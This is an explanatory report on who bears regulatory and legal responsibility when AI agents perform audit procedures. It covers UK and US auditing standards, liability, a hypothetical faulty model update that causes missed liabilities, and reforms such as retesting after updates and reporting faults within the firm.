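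The partner also has to decide whether the team has suitable resources, including technology. Partners can normally rely on the firm's approval of an agent unless they learn something that casts doubt on it. If the search for unrecorded liabilities went wrong, the firm's approval would be a poor defence for a partner who knew that the agent misread quarterly invoices and that the manufacturer's main contractor billed quarterly.

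The firm and the partner can both be at fault for the same error. For example, a firm's method might let teams accept an agent's conclusions on all payments below £50,000 without opening any invoices. If this does not produce enough evidence, the firm has approved a method that fails auditing standards, and the partner has signed an opinion without enough support. The FRC acknowledges that it may be hard to compare the persuasiveness of an AI tool's output with that of evidence from traditional approaches, so the failure might not be obvious to either the firm or the partner.

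### The FRC's position

In March 2026, the FRC stated that "the human auditor is always accountable" and that its guidance on generative and agentic AI did not alter this. Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards, said that accountability for audit quality lay with firms and Responsible Individuals, the people whom UK rules authorise to lead audits and sign the reports. *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by two lawyers at the law firm Kingsley Napley, also concludes that firms and partners remain fully responsible however advanced or autonomous a tool becomes.

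Inspectors judge audits against the standards, so a firm could not excuse a failed audit by showing that it had followed the guidance. It also would not breach a standard merely by departing from the guidance.

### The international standards on audit evidence

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards that the FRC adapts, is revising ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. It proposed a new version in October 2022 and later combined this work with revisions of ISA 330, on how auditors respond to assessed risks, and ISA 520, on analytical procedures. The existing standards apply in the meantime.

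The revision could change what an auditor has to do before relying on an agent's output. For example, the IAASB could clarify when a conclusion that software drew from an invoice counts as evidence and when the auditor must check the invoice itself. The revision would not move responsibility away from the firm or the partner, because ISQM 1 and ISA 220 cover that responsibility.

### General responsibilities and supervision in the United States

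The PCAOB's standard on general responsibilities, AS 1000, requires the auditor to be competent and independent, take due professional care, and exercise professional scepticism. Under its rules, "auditor" means a registered firm and the people associated with it. An agent can request a missing delivery note, but the firm and the people who use the agent are legally required to be sceptical about the answer.

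Under AS 1201, the supervision standard, the engagement partner is responsible for the audit and can have others help supervise it. Supervisors tell team members what to do, ask them to report significant problems, and review whether their work supports their conclusions. The right amount of supervision depends partly on each team member's knowledge, skill and ability.

The PCAOB wrote AS 1201 with people in mind, but a firm could apply the same logic to an agent. In *FinancialAuditBench*, models did far better on accounts payable than on accounts receivable. A firm with similar results would have good reason to supervise its agents much more closely when they test accounts receivable.

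### Evidence and documentation in the United States

In 2024, the PCAOB amended its standards on audit evidence (AS 1105) and responses to risk (AS 2301) to address technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. According to the notice the SEC published, the PCAOB did not intend them to address matters specific to AI or how a firm should evaluate its tools.

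The amendments apply to agents even though they are not specific to AI. Suppose an agent compares all 1,200 payments with the accruals and lists 60 as unusual. The auditor has to determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. Examining only the ten largest because the list was too long would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

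Another amendment, paragraph .10A of AS 1105, covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and then gave to the auditor. This includes the haulage invoice if the manufacturer's finance staff give the auditor a scan of it. The auditor has to evaluate whether the scan is reliable, and an agent that only extracts the date and amount has not done so. In October 2025, the PCAOB announced staff examples of how to apply the paragraph (PCAOB, 2025).

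Under AS 1215, the documentation standard, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, found and concluded. The file must also show who performed the work, who reviewed it, and when. If an agent vouched the haulage expense at 2 a.m. and a junior opened the finished paper at 9 a.m., the firm has to decide whether to record the junior as the preparer or the reviewer.

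Svetlana Gadzhieva, writing for CalCPA, California's society of accountants, describes similar rules for audits of private US companies, which follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). She says the audit file must explain the procedure, the basis for the conclusion and the significant judgements that auditors made about the output, and that noting the use of an AI tool is not enough. She also says an AI-generated exception report is not sufficient evidence on its own.

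Gadzhieva also points out that US auditors have no formal safe harbour, meaning steps they could follow to be protected from criticism. Firms largely believe that existing standards let them use AI if they validate it properly, but she says the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

### Quality control under QC 1000

QC 1000 is the PCAOB's closest equivalent to ISQM 1. The board postponed its effective date by a year, to 15 December 2026. Older interim standards remain in force until then, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB delays implementation of QC 1000 until December 2026*. The board amended QC 1000 on 9 September 2026, and the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November without changing the effective date.

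None of the amendments that the PCAOB (2026) announced mentions AI, but three could affect how firms manage agents:

- A firm can take its other responses to the same risk into account when it decides whether its quality control has a deficiency. Strong human review could therefore make up for a weakness in how the firm tested an agent.
- When a firm finds a deficiency on one audit, it has to evaluate whether similar ones exist elsewhere only if the problem resulted, or could result, in insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. An agent that misdates quarterly invoices would probably meet this condition if many audits used it to look for unrecorded liabilities.
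- Firms can discard documentation of their quality control system after five years instead of seven.

Because of the change in retention, a firm that stored an agent's test results and version history only with its quality control records might delete them two years before the files of the audits that relied on them. AS 1215 requires auditors to keep those files for seven years. Firms could avoid this mismatch by keeping the test results and version history for seven years too.

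QC 1000 may also change what inspectors look at. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspections to focus less on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control. An inspector examining the system could ask how the firm tested an agent used in thousands of audits, while a single file might show only that the team had used an approved tool.

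### Has the PCAOB started to write rules for agents?

The 2024 amendments came out of a research project on data and technology that the PCAOB began in 2017. In May 2026, the board still planned to research whether auditors' and companies' growing use of technology-based tools required it to act, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026). A consultation the following month listed data and technology, including AI and digital assets, as a potential project, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard setting priorities for the first time*.

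The PCAOB updated its agendas on 30 September and approved its 2026–2030 strategic plan on 19 November. Its short notices of both in *All Updates and News Releases* do not mention a standard on AI.

In June, the PCAOB launched a consultation process that lets registered firms ask the chief auditor's staff how an existing standard applies and receive an informal view (PCAOB staff, AAA Auditing Section newsletter, 2026). A firm could ask, for instance, who should sign as preparer when an agent has done a test. The staff do not plan to publish individual requests, though they may issue guidance on common questions.

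Regulators have also reorganised their enforcement staff. On 5 August 2026, the SEC created a unit for financial reporting and accounting, whose remit includes audit quality and independence. Mondaq's *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies* notes that this gives the SEC no new powers. Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) report in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* that on 10 November the PCAOB announced five specialised enforcement units, including a "Super Intelligence Unit". The name probably follows new federal terminology. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, the SEC now uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", in line with an executive order, but the legal standards have not changed.

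### Tool, assistant, specialist or service provider?

Auditing standards have separate requirements for software, team members, specialists and outside suppliers. The category chosen for an agent affects what people have to do, but not who is ultimately responsible. The table applies each category to an agent that has vouched the haulage expense.

| Category | What it covers | What would follow |
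|---|---|---|
| Tool | Software that auditors use in their procedures | The junior who ran the agent has performed the test, and a more senior colleague reviews the junior's work |
| Assistant | A person on the audit team | The agent has performed the test, and the junior's check could count as the review |
| Specialist | A person or firm with expertise outside accounting and auditing | The team evaluates the agent's competence and objectivity, and then its findings |
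| Service provider | An outside person or organisation that supplies a resource | The firm assesses what the supplier provides, and the team still has to perform and review the test |

Under present rules, an agent fits best as a tool. The FRC describes an "agentic AI tool" that can perform audit procedures, or parts of them, with appropriate human oversight. The PCAOB's explanation of its 2024 amendments defines a tool as specialised software that examines, sorts, filters and analyses information used as evidence, or otherwise generates information that "aids auditor judgment". An agent that extracts invoice dates clearly fits this definition, but the fit is looser for one that decides the goods moved in March and writes the conclusion, because the agent has made a judgement and the auditor might do no more than read it.

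If the agent is a tool, the junior who uses it and the senior who reviews the junior's work should normally both look at the test. The junior's reading of the output is part of performing the procedure, so the ordinary rules on review apply to it. If the agent is an assistant, the junior's reading would become the review, and only one person might look at the test. Treating the agent as a tool would also make seniors the preparers at a firm that replaced its juniors with agents and had seniors check the output.

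The wording of the standards makes it difficult to treat an agent as an assistant. ISA 220 defines the engagement team as partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures, apart from certain outside experts and internal auditors. If a firm hired a contractor in another country to vouch invoices, the contractor would join the team and the partner would be responsible for their direction and supervision, but software doing the same work would not join the team because it is not an individual. For the same reason, a critic agent can check another agent's working paper but cannot provide the human review that the file should record under AS 1215.

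An agent fits the specialist category even less well. Under both international and PCAOB standards, a specialist is a person or organisation with expertise in a field other than accounting or auditing, such as property valuation. An agent is neither, and when it vouches an expense it is doing audit work. A team might still use an agent to help value a building, but a human specialist or the auditor would have to take responsibility for the valuation.

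Under ISQM 1, a software company that supplies an agent can be a service provider, and the agent is the resource it supplies. The firm has to determine that the resource is suitable. The FRC applies the same principles to tools that firms build and those they buy. A firm that buys the vouching agent, the cloud service that runs it and the language model inside it from three different companies is still responsible for the result.

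In the US, the PCAOB can discipline people associated with a registered firm, a term the Sarbanes-Oxley Act extends to contractors and other entities that act as the firm's agent. "Agent" in the Act has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. A software supplier might conceivably fall within the definition if it took part in an audit, but its program would not, because the law does not treat a program as a person.

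### Sharing an agent's findings with the client

Agents that read every payment may find things a client would like to know, such as a supplier that charges one factory more than another. An auditor that passes these findings on too freely may start to look like an adviser. On 16 November 2026, the FRC published guidance on this risk after auditors asked for help applying its Ethical Standard. The guidance covers auditors using technology to obtain insights and sharing them with management or those who oversee it, such as an audit committee, as well as auditors giving a client access to technology so that it can generate the insights itself, according to Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*.

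The guidance explains existing requirements and adds no new ones. As described by Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, the risk arises where the work behind an insight is not part of the audit. The FRC lists four threats, which could arise at the manufacturer as follows:

- **Management:** The auditor's agents recommend which suppliers to drop, and the company acts on their advice every month. The auditor has effectively begun to help run the business.
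- **Self-review:** The auditor lets the finance team use its agents to calculate year-end accruals, and then has to audit those accruals.
- **Self-interest:** The auditor demonstrates an analysis that the company could not produce itself, and appears to be using the audit to win other work.
- **Familiarity:** The auditor regularly offers ideas on subjects unrelated to the audit, and an informed outsider could conclude that it has become too close to management.

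Not every finding needs this analysis. If an auditing standard requires the auditor to report something, such as a significant weakness in the company's controls, reporting it does not threaten independence. The auditor could easily justify raising the eight bills missing from the manufacturer's accounts, since they came from the search for misstatements. Wraight adds that the FRC does not expect auditors to document a formal assessment of every insight.

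The auditor cannot avoid these threats by attributing an insight to software. If an agent on the firm's platform sends the client's finance director a list of cheaper hauliers, the firm has given that advice. The permissions a firm sets for its agents therefore affect its independence as well as the quality of its audits. If an auditor had to approve each message before an agent sent it to the client, the auditor could check whether it belongs in an audit.

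### Discipline, damages and claims against vendors

An error by an agent can lead to three kinds of legal consequence, which have different purposes and tests.

In regulatory discipline, a public body decides whether a firm or a person broke professional requirements. The FRC, for example, can fine a firm or partner, or exclude a partner from audit work, without showing that an investor lost money. If an agent accepted the haulage expense without a delivery note or any other evidence of when the goods moved, the team would have performed an inadequate test even if the accounts happened to be right.

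Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB can also discipline firms and supervisors for failing to reasonably supervise an associated person who breaks the rules. An agent cannot be that person, so the board would have to base such a case on the conduct of the auditor who used the agent, or charge the firm or the partner directly with breaching auditing or quality control standards.

In England, an audited company can seek compensation by suing its auditor for breach of contract or negligence. If the auditor missed unrecorded liabilities and the manufacturer then paid a dividend out of profits that did not exist, the manufacturer might try to recover that amount from the auditor. A court would probably ask whether a reasonably competent auditor would have relied on the agent in that way, and whether the failure caused the loss. Investors have more difficulty claiming compensation, because the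 House of Lords held in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) that a public company's auditor generally owes no duty of care to people who buy shares in reliance on its accounts.

Investors in the United States have more ways to sue under federal securities law. In a fraud claim under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, they must show that the auditor acted with intent or, in most courts, recklessness. One misread invoice is unlikely to be enough, but a firm that kept using an agent after its own tests had shown serious faults would have a weaker defence. Investors who bought shares in an offering can also sue the auditor over audited accounts in the registration document without proving intent. The auditor can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts were accurate. Records of what people checked after the agent finished could be important evidence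 of this.

An audit firm's claim against a vendor depends mainly on their contract. The firm might argue that the software did not meet its specification, while the vendor might answer that the firm used it for a task it was not designed for. Many software contracts also cap the vendor's liability. If a firm pays £3 million in damages because of a faulty agent, and its contract limits claims to one year's fees of £400,000, it would still bear £2.6 million after recovering the maximum from the vendor. A successful claim also would not undo a regulator's finding against the firm or its partner. The audited company normally has no contract with the vendor, so it would usually turn to its auditor first.

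### Has an enforcement case turned on an agent's work?

Neither the FRC's announcements on AI nor the PCAOB's oversight updates from June to November 2026 describe an enforcement case that centered on an agent's work. This is limited evidence that no such case exists, because the PCAOB publishes its disciplinary orders separately. The FRC said in March that its guidance was not a response to quality deficiencies it had identified.

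The closest reported examples come from inspections, which can criticise an audit without punishing anyone. According to CalCPA, recent PCAOB reports cite firms that used AI to find unusual journal entries but did not document how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used, or how they evaluated false alarms. The missing documentation was a deficiency whether or not the software picked the right entries. These were anomaly detection tools, and Gadzhieva does not describe them as agents.

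Cases about agents will probably take time to appear. KPMG introduced its first agents for substantive testing in April 2025, and regulators often take several years to investigate an audit and publish a decision.

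## Is it enough to hold the firm and the partner responsible?

Under present rules, the firm and the engagement partner are responsible for an agent's work even if others built and tested the agent. This makes clear who is accountable when an audit fails. But the partner may have no way of knowing that the agent has changed, and the people who do know may have no duty to tell anyone outside their company.

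### The case for the present rule

When an audit goes wrong, the audited company can go to the audit firm without finding out whether the fault lay in the language model, the platform or a junior's use of it, because auditing rules settle in advance who is responsible. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding a responsible person among many contributors. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies it to the companies that design, deploy and use agents. If liability depended mainly on culpability, each company might try to escape it by pointing to the agent's relative autonomy. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that in a system of many agents, a chain of responsibility may have no single end point.

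A firm that can't blame its supplier also has a good reason to test what it buys. Financial Express reports that India's audit regulator tells firms not to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without evaluating the tool themselves.

Partners have also always answered for work they did not do. The partner on a large audit signs an opinion that depends on thousands of tests, many done by people the partner has barely met. Richard Moriarty, chief executive of the FRC, wants it to regulate the people accountable for deploying, using and controlling algorithms. He says in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief* that the regulator's role is "not to regulate algorithms" themselves. If an agent simply takes over a junior's work, there seems to be little reason to change who is responsible.

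### How an agent differs from a junior

A partner who doubts a junior's test can ask what the junior looked at and why they accepted it. The partner also hears from managers which juniors are careful. When an agent does the test, the partner knows mainly that a central team approved the agent, perhaps before its latest update. Checking all 180 payments in the search for unrecorded liabilities would take 30 hours, and the partner has many other areas to consider.

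Juniors also make different mistakes from one another. If one misunderstands how to date a repair, the error affects the few audits that junior works on. A fault in a shared agent can affect hundreds of audits in the same month.

Holding the firm responsible may not ensure that companies are paid in full if many of them have claims against it. Suppose 40 companies each have a valid claim for £5 million against the same firm. If the firm has £120 million in insurance and capital to meet the £200 million in claims, the companies will recover only 60% of what it owes them. In England, investors who bought shares in those companies would usually have no claim against the firm.

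### An update that goes wrong

A hypothetical failure shows how the parties can differ in what they know and control. A UK firm uses the same agents to search for unrecorded liabilities on 600 audits. If an invoice does not show when the supplier did the work, the agents refer it to an auditor. In May, the company that supplies the language model releases a new version, which tends to use the invoice date instead of referring the invoice. The agents therefore treat an invoice dated 14 April for the "final visit of the spring programme" as an April cost, even if the contractor made the visit in March.

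The platform builder, a technology company in the firm's global network, tests the new version on 500 invoices. Accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, so the company installs the update. Only ten of the test invoices lack service dates. The old version correctly referred all ten, but the new one gets eight wrong. The UK firm's certification team sees the higher overall accuracy and decides not to recertify the agents.

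On 500 of the audits, the resulting errors are too small to matter. On the other 100, the agents reach wrong conclusions about nine of the 180 payments on each audit and so miss material liabilities. As in the earlier example, a senior who checks 25 payments at random has a 40% chance of catching none of the errors. On about 60 of these 100 audits, the senior finds an error, investigates and gets the accounts corrected, but treats it as an isolated mistake and tells nobody outside the team. On the other 40, the senior finds nothing, and the partner signs an opinion on accounts that are materially wrong.

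| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done | What it should have recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The new version is less likely to report missing information | Warned customers and kept the old version available | Differences between the versions and the results of its tests |
| Platform builder | The update failed on eight of ten undated invoices | Delayed the update, or added a rule to send undated invoices to an auditor | The date of the update and the test results for each type of invoice |
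| Certification team | The firm relied on the agents to refer unclear invoices | Asked for results on those invoices and recertified the agents | Its reasons for not recertifying |
| Audit team and partner | Any errors in the payments they checked | Checked more invoices, especially vague ones | The agents' version, the payments checked and the evidence for each conclusion |

The best clue was a drop in referrals, which was visible only to someone who could see all the audits. Before the update, the agents referred an average of four payments per search, and afterwards only one. A team that received one referral would have had little reason for suspicion, because even the old version would have produced one or none in about one search in 11 if referrals occurred at random. Across 600 searches, however, the total fell from about 2,400 to 600, which a central team could hardly mistake for chance.

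### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. He started from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means a person has to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for using it as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it departs from the specification.

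A machine that learns while in use can upset this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and the company loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

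The faulty update fits this argument poorly. A supplier changed the model, and people in the network and the firm accepted the new version; the agents did not change by learning from the firm's audits. These people could not predict the new version's answer to every invoice, but they could have expected it to treat some unclear invoices differently and checked those results. Matthias himself allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers. Similarly, a firm can be responsible for choosing an agent and for how much it relies on that agent.

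He also considers having a human expert verify every result, but rejects this for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer because it is meant for places without an expert. Audit firms employ many experts, who searched for unrecorded liabilities before the firms had agents. A firm that does not trust its agents can go back to having its experts do the search.

Matthias's argument is stronger when he says that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. Full review could use up the time that agents save, and clients may negotiate fees that leave firms less money for checking. KPMG International negotiated a lower fee from its own auditor by arguing that AI would make the work cheaper, according to The Irish Times. But a firm that finds full review too expensive still decides what to do next, and it can rely less on the agents or turn down the audit.

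An agent that kept learning from auditors' corrections would be more like the lift. Its behaviour would change after the firm certified it, so the certification would no longer describe it accurately. But the firm would still have chosen to let it learn during audits.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to close the gap. One, described in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), is vicarious responsibility, in which a person takes responsibility for harm caused by something connected to them. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus on any answer to the moral problem. The law can decide who pays without that consensus, just as employers often pay for harm their employees cause. But the moral question is harder to avoid when a regulator decides whether a particular partner deserves a fine or exclusion from audit work.

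### Can the partner become a scapegoat?

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes cases where the nearest person gets too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a complex system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

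One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to the pilots, who misunderstood the situation and made it worse. Airbus already knew of a problem with the sensors and was replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

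Elish identifies two rules that encourage this outcome. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed under these rules.

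An audit firm can create a similar problem by certifying an agent on the assumption that reviewers will catch its remaining errors. In the hypothetical update, the agents' overall accuracy stays within the firm's tolerance, so on paper the fault lies with the 40 seniors who missed the errors and the partners who relied on them.

The idea of a moral crumple zone does not fit the firm, which chose the agents, decided how much review they needed and earned the fees. It only partly fits the partner. Flight 447's pilots had about four minutes, whereas a partner usually has weeks, can consult specialists and can refuse to sign. The partner may also share in the profits from using agents. But if nobody told the partner about the update, they could not have known to look for its effects.

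The senior is more exposed, because the working paper records their review and they may have had no say in how many payments to check. In an interview with ITPro, Donna Wilczek of Basware warned that employees with a long queue of cases may "absorb the blame" for decisions that a system has effectively already made.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software after months of inquiries. Audit failures also tend to emerge slowly, so investigators would have time to trace the update if the firm had kept the records.

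Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so her cases do not show that regulators will treat partners unfairly. In *AI – the future of audit*, Jones and Highley (2026), two lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, expect inquiries into failed audits to extend beyond the audit team to the firm's systems of quality management. In the update case, such an inquiry would find that the firm deserves most of the responsibility. The partners should still have to explain why they thought 25 payments were enough, but punishing only them would not fix the cause of all 40 failures.

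### Which reforms would have prevented the failure?

The most direct remedy is to test the agents again after an update. The FRC says a firm "may choose" to recertify a tool after an update that materially alters its performance, and it calls control over updates an important way to reduce risk. But the certification team in the example could argue that an increase in accuracy from 97% to 98% did not call for recertification.

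A firm could instead rerun a fixed set of difficult cases after every update and have a person check each changed answer. Among the 500 test invoices, the update introduced eight errors and corrected 13. If no other answers changed, checking those 21 at ten minutes each would take three and a half hours and reveal the fault before it reached any audit. Full recertification would take longer and could delay useful updates. The shorter test would still miss changed answers on any type of invoice the firm had not included.

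Naming an owner for each workflow could make somebody responsible for ordering this test. Daria Hvizdalova of Make told ITPro that if nobody's name is on a workflow, "it shouldn't be running". Wilczek says accountability should follow ownership of the process, "not proximity to the mistake". Both work for software companies, but their proposal would require little of an audit firm.

The owner would need the test results and the power to stop the agents, because otherwise they would be blamed for errors they couldn't prevent. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, recommend that companies be ready to restrict, reconfigure or suspend an agent that exceeds its authority. An audit firm would need the same powers over an agent that gives wrong answers.

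It would also have helped if teams had reported tool failures within the firm, because about 60 teams found the fault. If the 100 affected searches were spread evenly over ten weeks, about six teams would have found an error in the first week. If they had reported it and the firm had suspended the agents at the end of the second week, about eight audits would have had unnoticed errors, instead of 40. The firm might also have corrected those eight before the partners signed.

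A reporting rule would have to cover errors that a team had already corrected, and somebody would have to investigate the false alarms. The FRC suggests monitoring tools for patterns of failure and unexpected behaviour. In December 2026, it also published a paper on how firms can design procedures to monitor their quality management (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*).

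Reporting between firms would be harder. Two firms that use the same model could warn each other of a fault, but the first to report might give evidence to people who want to sue it. A regulator could collect reports and publish them without naming the firms. This would probably help smaller firms most, since they have fewer audits in which to notice a pattern.

### Which reforms would help afterwards?

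Logs could save the firm a lot of work once it knew about the failure, though they would not have prevented it. Without them, the firm might have to repeat the search on all 600 audits, which would take 18,000 hours at 30 hours each. If the logs showed the model version and the source of each service date, the firm could identify the 100 seriously affected audits and spend 3,000 hours on them. However, the firm would have to store more confidential client data, keep it secure and possibly hand it over in a lawsuit.

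An audit file that gives only the agents' version would not show what an update changed, so the firm would also need a record of each update and who approved it.

Inspectors who look mainly at individual audits may not recognise a shared fault. According to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, the PCAOB examines each Big Four firm as a whole and also reviews 50 to 60 of its audits a year, chosen by risk. Suppose inspectors instead chose 55 at random from a firm's 2,000 audits, of which 40 had the missed liabilities. They would have about a 32% chance of choosing none of the 40 and a 37% chance of choosing exactly one, which they might take for one team's mistake. An inspector who asked for the update's test results could find the fault without reviewing any of those audits.

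Inspecting central tools would require people who understand both auditing and language models, and might leave less time for individual audits. Firms might also describe a tool that passed inspection as approved by the regulator. In the US, the PCAOB's chair wants more attention to firms' quality control systems. But Corso (2026), in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, reports that in June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate those systems. Without that evaluation, the board's own inspectors would have to do more of the work of finding faults in central tools.

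Firms could also tell audit committees which procedures agents performed and whether anyone later found a fault in them. This would be cheap and would help the 40 companies correct their accounts. But it would do little to prevent the failure, since a committee chair who learned in May that the firm had updated its model would not know whether to worry. Regular disclosures could also turn into standard wording that nobody reads.

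Making vendors liable would give them a stronger reason to warn customers about changes. Jones and Highley think liability is unlikely to shift to technology providers, which will probably exclude it in their standard terms, though no court has tested this. A company that supplies a general-purpose model may not know that an audit firm depends on the model to refer undated invoices. The supplier might charge heavily for the risk or refuse it, and a small audit firm would have little power to negotiate. An audit firm that expected to recover all its losses would also have less reason to test the agents itself.

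More modest contract terms would probably do more good. The supplier could promise advance notice of updates, access to the old version for several months and help with investigations. The firm would still be liable to its clients but would be more likely to avoid the failure. Of all these reforms, retesting difficult cases and reporting faults within the firm would have prevented the most harm for the least money.

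### Detailed guidance or general principles?

The update also shows why people disagree about how specific the rules should be. The general principle that technology must be suitable for its purpose allowed the certification team to decide that higher average accuracy was enough. A specific rule to retest difficult cases after every model change would have caught the fault. But a rule to review at least 25 payments would have made no difference, because all 40 teams already did that.

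International standard-setters have so far kept their standards based on principles and added optional guidance. The IAASB consulted more than 240 people from six continents in late 2025. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), a key message was that the existing quality management standards provide a strong foundation. Participants also wanted more practical help applying them to AI. In August 2026, the IAASB proposed changes to its standards on audit evidence, including a new definition of evidence for a digital environment.

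Accounting firms want to know what inspectors will accept, but some fear inspections that focus on formalities. In comments to the PCAOB in May 2026, auditors asked for regular guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The Texas Society of CPAs suggested a "rapid response" group that could issue guidance quickly. RSM's US firm wanted inspectors to focus on whether auditors used sound judgement in critical areas, rather than on "documentation formalities". In the update case, though, the record of who approved a new model version could look like a formality, even though somebody may need it later to trace the fault.

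Investors' letters had different priorities. Bloomberg Law reports that the PCAOB's investor advisory group asked the board to focus on the highest risks, including auditors based in China and the growth of private capital. The ratings agency S&P Global wanted more information about how auditors performed in areas of significant judgement. That information could help investors compare firms, but it might not reveal a fault in an agent that dates invoices.

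Regulators have taken different approaches. India's regulator wants governance to depend on risk, so an agent that selects and tests samples would need more scrutiny than a translation tool, Financial Express reports. Dutch firms had no concrete guidelines as of April 2026, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse toezichthouder* (2026). The FRC prefers worked examples to fixed requirements. It is preparing more examples and may issue guidance on how to evaluate outputs that require qualitative judgement, according to DataSnipper.

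Professional bodies have asked for more detail on some subjects. Daniel Clark of ICAEW was disappointed that the FRC had "buried" its discussion of automation bias in a single paragraph. He thought the FRC said far more about process and compliance than about how auditors should challenge an answer that sounds confident but is wrong.

In November 2026, the IAASB published the first of four guides on applying its quality management standards to AI tools. The guides add no new requirements. Grant Thornton Malta expects the other three during 2027, covering what firms do before deploying a tool, how they use it on individual audits, and monitoring and remediation after deployment. The guide on monitoring and remediation would be the most relevant to the faulty update.
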